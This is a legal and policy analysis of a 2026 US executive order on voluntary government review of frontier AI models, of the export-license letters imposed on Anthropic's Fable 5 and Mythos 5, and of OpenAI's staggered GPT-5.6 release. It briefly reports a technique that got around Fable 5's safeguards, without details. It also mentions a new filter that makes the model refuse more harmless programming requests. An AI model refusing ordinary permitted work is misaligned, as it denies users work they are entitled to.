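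Sacks interpreted this narrowly. He wrote that people in the discussions he had joined had agreed that the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to new version numbers of existing models. The order contains no such limit. It refers to a threshold level of capability, whereas a step change is an improvement over earlier models.

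On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. If the NSA kept its threshold at the level of Mythos, every leading model, including minor updates, would eventually exceed it. Sacks's reading would hold only if the NSA kept raising the threshold. The order directs agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, which allows them to raise the threshold but doesn't require it.

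Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction. He objected to the discretion it gives the NSA Director, which he called a "dangerous precedent" because officials could turn the policy against a company they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. A designation carries no penalty, which limits the damage. But a company could hardly contest a classified threshold it had never seen, and officials could also hurt it through their choice of trusted partners. The worry has some basis in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic a few months earlier.

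Others who welcomed the order had the same concern. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, approved of the attempt to avoid mandatory licensing but warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for officials who used the partnerships to make companies change their products. He also complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled", and called the order partly a rehash of Biden's. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110.

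Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Their praise is weak evidence that the framework would be easy to follow, because all three already had testing agreements with CAISI and none had anything to gain from criticizing a voluntary program on its first day. OpenAI's Lehane also called for safety frameworks to continue to come from "democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad public input, but a classified benchmark leaves little room for public input.

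Sacks also addressed the fear that the program would become an "FDA for AI". He wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Section 3(c) is narrower, because it only prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for such a regime.

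## What the no-licensing clause of Executive Order 14409 excludes

Lawyers have described Section 3(c) as everything from a disclaimer to a ban. As published in the Federal Register, it provides that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

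### The wording of section 3(c)

The phrase "in this section" limits the no-licensing clause to section 3, which contains the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The clause does not apply to other sections, other executive orders or any statute. Several summaries omit this limit. The White House fact sheet leaves out "in this section" and the word "new" before "AI models". Levi and colleagues apply the clause to the whole order. Two other law firm summaries, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, limit it to section 3.

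Reading the clause as covering the whole order, rather than only its own section, does little harm by itself, because nobody would interpret an instruction to hire cybersecurity specialists as a power to license AI models. It is a more serious mistake to infer from "nothing in this order authorizes licensing" that no law authorizes it, since that is a claim about every statute Congress has passed.

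The most important words are "construed to authorize", which govern how section 3 is interpreted. They withhold authority without forbidding anything. Suppose a company's travel policy says "Nothing in this policy authorizes first-class tickets." An employee whose contract entitles her to fly first class can still do so, because her permission doesn't come from the policy. If the policy said "Employees must not buy first-class tickets", it would conflict with her contract.

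Executive Order 14409 states that the Secretary of the Treasury "shall form" a clearinghouse and that the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall release" directives. It contains no similar command forbidding agencies to require a license for an AI model.

The word "creation" in the clause suggests a new requirement, so the clause may not cover applying an existing licensing rule. The word "governmental" excludes private demands, such as an insurer's refusal to cover a developer without a safety certificate. A state licensing law would be governmental, but it would not depend on section 3 for its authority. *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order does not address whether federal policy overrides state AI laws (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

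"Licensing, preclearance, or permitting" all mean getting permission first, so the clause doesn't cover the many forms of regulation that don't involve permission. Its list of activities runs from training a model to selling it, including publishing open weights, but omits use by customers. The table applies the clause's wording to several possible federal rules.

| Possible rule | Does it match the wording of section 3(c)? |
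|---|---|
| A license for any company that trains a frontier model | Yes |
| Approval of each new model before release, as for drugs | Yes |
| Quarterly reports, as in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft | No, because no official approves the report |
| Compulsory testing with no pass mark | No, because the developer can release the model whatever the result |
| A compulsory 30-day wait before release | Unclear, because the wait blocks release for a time but ends without an official's approval |
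| An order to withdraw a model already on sale | Probably not, because the model is no longer new and the developer did not need permission to release it |
| Permission for a hospital to use a model | Probably not, because the list omits use |

A "no" in the table does not mean that section 3 authorizes the rule. For example, an official could not base compulsory tests on section 3, because it calls for a "voluntary framework". Someone opposing those tests would have to rely on the word "voluntary" or on the lack of a statute, since section 3(c) would not help.

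### How sections 5(a) and 5(c) affect it

Section 5(a), the standard clause that preserves agencies' legal authority, applies to everything "in this order", including section 3(c). Section 3(c) would therefore conflict with section 5(a) if it took away a licensing power that a statute gives an agency.

Someone who reads section 3(c) as a ban could reply that section 5(a) is boilerplate, since Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports has the same wording (Ballotpedia, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). They could also argue that a specific provision usually prevails over a general one. But lawyers need that rule only when two provisions conflict, and these two do not conflict if section 3(c) applies only to section 3.

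The better reply is that a ban on licensing would be compatible with section 5(a), because a president who tells an agency not to use a power leaves the power intact. This is correct, so section 5(a) alone can't settle whether the order bans licensing. But the order would still have to tell agencies not to require licenses, and the words "construed to authorize" are a poor way to give that instruction.

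Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue an agency just for violating section 3(c), even if that section were a ban on licensing.

### A prohibition or a disclaimer

Many lawyers gave the clause the stronger reading. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing. One law firm called the clause an "explicit prohibition" in the National Law Review, and another, Linklaters (2026), described the "ban on mandatory AI preclearance" as "legally effective". In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a supporter of mandatory review lamented that the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI.

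These pieces assert the reading more than they argue for it, but there is a good case for it. The order names no statute that could support licensing, so if section 3(c) meant only that section 3 creates no licensing power, it would state the obvious. Lawyers prefer readings that give every clause some effect, and an instruction not to license would have one. The list of activities also supports this reading. The framework deals with access to models before their release, yet the clause extends to development and publication, as if the president were setting a general policy. In section 1, Trump also credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet and Sacks's statement that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime suggest that people close to the president understood the clause broadly.

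On the narrower reading, section 3(c) is a disclaimer that keeps officials from using section 3 as a source of licensing power. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats it this way, and Pillsbury wrote that the order "does not create" a licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay critical of the order, explains that the administration could not lawfully have set up licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, so the disclaimer gave up no power the president had.

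The text supports the narrower reading. The drafters limited the clause to one section, wrote it as a rule of interpretation, and used the same "nothing … shall be construed" wording as in section 5(a), where it plainly doesn't prohibit anything. A reader can interpret the clause as a ban on licensing only by ignoring "in this section" and replacing "authorize" with "permit any agency to impose".

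The clause could still serve a purpose under this reading. Congress gives some powers to the president, who then delegates them to agencies by executive order, as Obama did with the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. Trump's order opens by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general, so an official might claim that section 3 implicitly delegated one of these powers. Section 3(c) blocks that claim. Even if the clause were redundant, executive orders often state the obvious, as section 5(b) does when it tells agencies to follow the law.

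The drafting history is also consistent with reading the clause as a limit on section 3 alone. The clause was already in the leaked May draft, from which Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted it, although Just Security's essay on the "right map" describes it as a later addition. Frazier and Rozenshtein explained that the drafters expected critics to call the framework a back door to licensing and wrote the disclaimer to answer them. To serve that purpose, the clause only has to prevent section 3 from becoming a source of power. The clause was in the draft when critics stopped the May signing, so it evidently did not reassure them.

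Some of the stronger descriptions are compatible with the narrower reading. The *National Law Review* article later says that the order prohibits *construing* its provisions as authority for licensing, which is nearly right. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, wrote that the order bars the government from turning the framework into a licensing requirement, which is also a claim about the framework alone. Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight by Invitation*, took the middle position that the text "all but forecloses" an FDA for AI. That is a reasonable prediction about policy in June 2026, but the clause rules out only one legal route to such an agency.

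### Five test cases

If the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) cited section 3 to demand an unreleased model, the developer could refuse based on section 3(b) alone. That section calls for a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give access. Section 3(c) would become relevant if the director also barred the developer from releasing the model until the agency had seen it, because that would be preclearance. To enforce either demand, the government would have to show a court some other legal authority. Section 5(c) would not hurt the developer's case, because the developer would be arguing that the agency lacked legal authority, not that the order gave the developer a right.

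Section 3(c) does not, however, stop the Commerce Department from requiring a license under another statute, because that authority does not come from "this section", and section 5(a) preserves "the authority granted by law" to a department. The requirement may still be unlawful, but only if it exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. The department imposed such a requirement on June 12. Its letter to Anthropic cited the Export Control Reform Act, according to Mayer Brown, and an existing export regulation, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

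The case is harder if an agency uses another statute to punish developers for staying out of the framework. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, came close to describing this when a congressman asked him at a House hearing whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's pathway. A license imposed for that reason would make the framework much less voluntary, but it would still rest on export law. The developer's best argument would be that Congress did not write the export statute for this purpose. The developer could also cite section 3(c) as evidence that the president had not meant to make the framework compulsory, but the clause would not decide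 the case.

An agency that buys AI services could also make participation in the framework a condition of its contracts. Section 3(c) probably allows this because of the word "mandatory", since a company can turn down the contract and still release its model. The agency would need to rely on procurement law, which section 5(a) leaves intact, because section 3 describes a voluntary arrangement. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify any consequences for not taking part, which leaves agencies room to offer incentives. Hayes and colleagues expect voluntary terms to appear in procurement standards and contracts, and Taft thinks the classified benchmark may appear there too.

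A government contract could even forbid the supplier to release any model, including to private customers, until an official approves it. The supplier could then avoid preclearance only by giving up government work. A company that depended on federal contracts might fairly call that mandatory, but a court would be more likely to ask whether the company had a legal choice, and it would have one. The agency would also have to explain why its purchase justified control over sales to everyone else, and procurement law might not support that.

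Section 3(c) would have no effect on a law requiring licenses for frontier models, because an executive order cannot limit a statute. Section 5(b) also requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which would include the licensing law. Trump could veto the bill, but he would do so under the Constitution, not the order. The Congressional Research Service listed federal requirements for testing models before release among the options Congress might consider. On the day of the signing, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make the order's benchmarking and early access mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Making them mandatory would not create a license if developers could still release a model after a bad result.

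Finally, a later president could amend the order to delete section 3(c). Nothing in the order prevents this, and Linklaters warned its clients that presidents can easily revise or repeal executive orders. Trump's June 2025 cybersecurity order, for example, struck out a section of Biden's order and inserted a new one.

Deleting the clause would not create a power to license, however, because the president would still need a statute. Any president, including Trump, could leave section 3(c) unchanged and sign a new order telling an agency to require licenses under an existing statute. The two orders would not conflict in law, because the power to license would come from the statute rather than section 3.

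### What the clause does achieve

Section 3(c) is a public statement of policy. It shows that in June 2026 the president did not want the new framework to become a licensing system, and the White House publicized this in its fact sheet. The government suffers politically if it later seems to depart from such a statement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the clause and calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. This is a fair criticism of policy, but it would go too far as a legal claim, because the Commerce Department did not rely on section 3 when it restricted Anthropic's models.

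The clause instructs the departments designing the framework not to cite section 3 as authority for a compulsory approval step. Their lawyers would have to object to such a step, and the White House could overrule or dismiss an official who went ahead. This protection depends on the president continuing to want it.

A company can also cite the clause when it contests a license requirement. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gave the June 2 order as one of two reasons to doubt that the restriction on Anthropic would survive a court challenge. The clause would help most against an agency that claimed section 3 as its authority. If the agency relied on its own statute, the company could argue that it had departed from the president's stated policy without explaining why, which may help show that the decision was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. But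 Congress has barred most review under that act in export control cases, so a developer would have to make the argument mainly to the officials who imposed the license requirement.

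## June 2026: the export license imposed on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few of the company's cyber defense partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities.

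Federal agencies had until August 1 to design the order's voluntary framework, so Anthropic had arranged its own reviews. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped its staff test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

### Three letters in 18 days

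At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a license, "until further notice", before it exported or transferred either model or gave any foreign national access to it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

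Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the weakness could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government published no technical evidence, and Anthropic said it had been given only verbal evidence. Anthropic also said that several weaker models already on the market could produce the same results. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so outsiders could check this claim.

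Officials may also have imposed the license because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston, were also covered. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone within hours. It said hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the product. Its older models stayed online.

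The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, except those with permanent residency. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the restriction was hindering legitimate defensive work.

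Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. An annex listed the organizations, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until June 30, when he withdrew the remaining requirements. Fable 5 was back online the next day.

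| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for all foreign nationals and all exports | The same |
| June 26 | No license required for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required |

Commerce provided the relief by changing the license requirement itself, and none of the three letters granted a license. This affected which agencies had a say, because the State, Defense and Energy Departments review export license applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter.

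### The legal theory

Lutnick's June 12 letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

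The department did not publish its reasoning, but the letter implies an argument with four steps:

1. The models are "technology", which export law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item.
2. Anthropic "releases" this technology to a foreign national by letting that person use a model.
3. If the user is abroad, the release is an ordinary export. If the user is in the United States, it is a deemed export to the user's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
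4. Some foreign users might pass the technology to a hostile intelligence service, so Anthropic needs a license for all of them.

Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, although its 2025 rule controlled model weights. The definition of technology covers information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but Lutnick did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would be necessary.

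The claim about release is the most doubtful. Fable 5's users received only answers, while its weights, code and design stayed on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives three reasons why this is probably not a release:

- In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one because it does not reveal the technology.
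- The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and a cloud customer is in much the same position as a Fable user.
- The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backward from object code to source code, and the regulations still do not count giving a foreign national object code as a deemed export.

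The point about cloud computing has good support in the department's own documents. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the bureau still had on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use. The bill is weaker evidence, because Congress sometimes spells out a power an agency already has, but it suggests many lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to control remote use.

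The letter's geographic reach is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, yet Lutnick restricted access for citizens of every country. The department could reply that a customer in a friendly country might pass a model's answers to a hostile country. That argument would support requiring a license for customers who seemed likely to do so, but it is much weaker for a British hospital or an engineer whom Anthropic had employed for years.

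The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. This would have been hard to combine with the company's best argument, which depended on users never having received the model.

### Other legal routes

The department could instead have put the models on its public list of controlled items. The Harvard essay considers this unlikely on the grounds that the 2025 entry for model weights had already been rescinded, but the entry was still in the regulations. The entry covered only weights, so enforcing it would not have controlled remote use.

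Mayer Brown suggests category 0Y521, a temporary classification for items that do not yet have their own entry on the list. The department could have used it to publish technical thresholds that applied to every developer. Other companies would then have known whether their models were covered. But a listed model is controlled only when someone exports it, so the department would have faced the same argument about remote use.

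Another possibility was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Biden had used for his proposals on foreign cloud customers. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, imposed under that act, already cover some cloud services. But the act does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and a court might well decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. According to the Harvard essay, the Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

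### The case for Commerce

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, called the legal authority for the letter "plausible". A control on the weights is the easiest part to defend, because the weights are the technology itself, and a foreign employee who works with them directly receives that technology in a way that a customer does not.

The department's best argument for applying the license requirement to customers is based on the model's answers. If a model gives a foreign user information necessary to develop or use a hacking tool that is already subject to export controls, that information could itself count as technology under the regulations, and the user has plainly received it. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, the department could say that the only safe course was to block foreign users altogether.

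On this view, the letter's legality depends largely on how well the filters worked. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help with. It also argues that an answer the model has not yet given is only potential access. The department could have met the first objection by naming those answers and items in the letter, but the second would remain.

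The department could also argue that many answers together amount to a copy. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to its models. But because distillation takes so many questions, a limit on suspicious bulk use would address it with far less disruption than a ban on individual customers.

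The models' reported hacking abilities also helped the department's case. Mayer Brown accepts that they give the finding about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues that a government cannot "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late.

A court would probably have upheld a control on the weights. It might have upheld a control on specific kinds of answers if the government had produced good evidence. But the department restricted every use of both models by every foreign national, and its own earlier opinions contradict the theory it needed to justify that.

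### Questions from Congress

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what criteria the department would use to restore access and who would make that decision.

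The members' most important legal question was whether the department had followed section 4817. They wrote that the section requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked what authority the department had to skip these steps if it had done so.

They requested a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. The department does not appear to have published one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some of the same questions at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. He said that "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for these letters as for licenses.

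This answer is adequate for section 744.22, which lets the bureau inform a company directly. It does not address the members' question of whether section 4817 has its own procedure. If it does, the department could have relied on section 744.22 alone, but Lutnick had cited both sections.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did that kind of assessment. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from both before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still have a dangerous gap. But CAISI's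 findings are not public, so the public cannot tell whether they supported the decision to restrict the models.

### A letter instead of a rule

The department had used is-informed letters before, mainly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to keep a product from every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters often come before a broader public rule.

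The department sought public comment on its 2024 reporting proposal but never finished the rule. In June 2026, a single letter took two models off the market the evening it arrived. The public learned the letter's exact wording only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

The government had not published any criteria, so other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. Anthropic could apply for a license, but Lutnick had not explained what it would have to show to get one. Hoefer describes two standards the government might have been using. Under an incremental standard, it would restrict a model only if the model gave adversaries something they could not get elsewhere. Under a capability standard, it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others had the same ability. Anthropic's defense that weaker models could do the same things succeeds under the incremental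 standard but is irrelevant under the capability standard, which would leave almost every leading model open to restriction.

Anthropic accepted the idea of a government veto but argued in June that such a power should come from a statute with a transparent and fair process. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government be able to block a model that independent testing showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* likewise supported oversight but called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

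A rule would also have given the department time to consider narrower measures. Two weeks after the ban, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, and the published parts of the letters do not explain why it could not have done so on June 12. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a standard process with remedies proportionate to the problem. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers, as he says happened with satellites and encryption. He considers controlling too little equally dangerous, and doubts that technical fixes are ever permanent. The argument for acting quickly is that someone could exploit a dangerous weakness in a public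 model before a comment period ended.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued over the letter, asking a federal court in Washington to throw out the restriction on the grounds that the department had exceeded its authority under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That is one of the few arguments ECRA leaves open to challengers. Lutnick lifted the restriction a week later, which gave the government a good argument that the case was moot. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's argument.

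Because the letter went only to Anthropic, it also raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing the company. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. This evidence is circumstantial, and the department lifted the restriction quickly, which makes punishment somewhat less likely. But the administration had already tried to exclude Anthropic from government business.

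That separate dispute, over Anthropic's limits on military use, led to the supply chain risk label. The Pentagon had demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of the models. On February 24, Hegseth threatened either to apply the label or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models without the limits. He chose the label, which the Pentagon applied under two statutes. On August 27, the federal district court in Northern California ruled that one designation was unlawful and that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute behind that designation is broader because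 it covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, while the California court's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

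### What Anthropic promised

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new risk evaluation and on promises from Anthropic. According to Baran, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, to tell the government about malicious use of the two models, and to work with it on protocols for releasing current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

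Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, the filter would make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On the same day, the company published a more detailed list of commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- **Early access:** Government testers would get expanded access before release to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security. They would also get the safeguards and help from Anthropic's technical staff.
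- **Information:** Anthropic would quickly notify officials of serious weaknesses in its safeguards and show them its reports on misuse before publication. It would also join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under Executive Order 14409.
- **Resources:** The company would set up teams to work on shared priorities with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
- **Standards:** It would help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

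The June 2 order had asked developers to do much of this voluntarily. Anthropic made its promises while the government was blocking its main product, so they were voluntary only in a limited sense. The published list did not give officials a veto over future releases. The phrase "release protocols" in Baran's account of the letter is vaguer and could cover anything from advance notice to an agreed waiting period.

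### The precedent

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement without giving up the legal theory behind it. If the department decides another model poses a similar risk, it can send another letter without changing a regulation or asking Congress. The no-licensing clause of Executive Order 14409 would not prevent this.

The episode is a weak legal precedent, because an agency cannot expand its authority under a statute by acting as if it had more. The next company to receive a letter could challenge it using the department's own earlier opinions. But the company would have to find a court willing to hear the case and, unless it won an early injunction, keep its product offline until the court ruled. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the license requirement in 18 days, much faster than most lawsuits.

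Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a shift from controlling who possesses a technology to controlling who can use its capabilities. If remote use is an export, the department's power could reach well beyond frontier models. Mayer Brown warns that a company selling an online tool that finds software vulnerabilities might need a license to serve foreign customers, or even to let some of its own engineers maintain the system. The law firm also describes a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with these two models' offensive abilities. The three letters do not make clear which reading is right.

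## June to October 2026: government review before release under an unpublished framework

Federal agencies had until August 1, 2026, to design the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, but OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready in June. The company had already promised to comply with the order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. No procedure existed yet, so OpenAI and the White House improvised one.

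### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. An anonymous source told the outlet that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

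On June 26, about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement described them as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" and said the company was limiting the preview at the government's request. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. He also wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

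OpenAI's descriptions of the officials' role differ in tone. The company said it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, CNN). The two descriptions describe the same process if OpenAI waited for the feedback before giving a customer access.

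A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. In public, OpenAI stressed the model's limits, saying that in tests against Firefox and Chrome it had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting its model as safe enough to sell.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary.

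The official was right about the law, since no statute or rule required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie's (2026) Bloomberg report, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. Altman said on the day of the release that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't judge whether the review made the model safer.

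### Thirteen days, and the cost of refusing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days later than Altman said the company had planned. Some of that delay might have happened anyway. Axios reported that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. The company also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts.

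The sequence was close to the one in Executive Order 14409. Officials had about a month of previews, and the trusted partners then had exclusive access to the model for 13 days. The order sets no limit on that second period, so even a framework that followed it exactly could have produced the same delay.

No account of the talks describes a threat against OpenAI, and the order sets no penalty for declining. But OpenAI agreed, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. It had good reason to worry, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had imposed an export license requirement on Anthropic's models, and Fable 5 was still offline when the GPT-5.6 preview began. David Sacks had said that Anthropic refused to fix a weakness or withdraw the model before the requirement was imposed. If he was right, that is the closest example of a company refusing. The comparison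 is loose, however, because Anthropic gave a different account and its model was already public.

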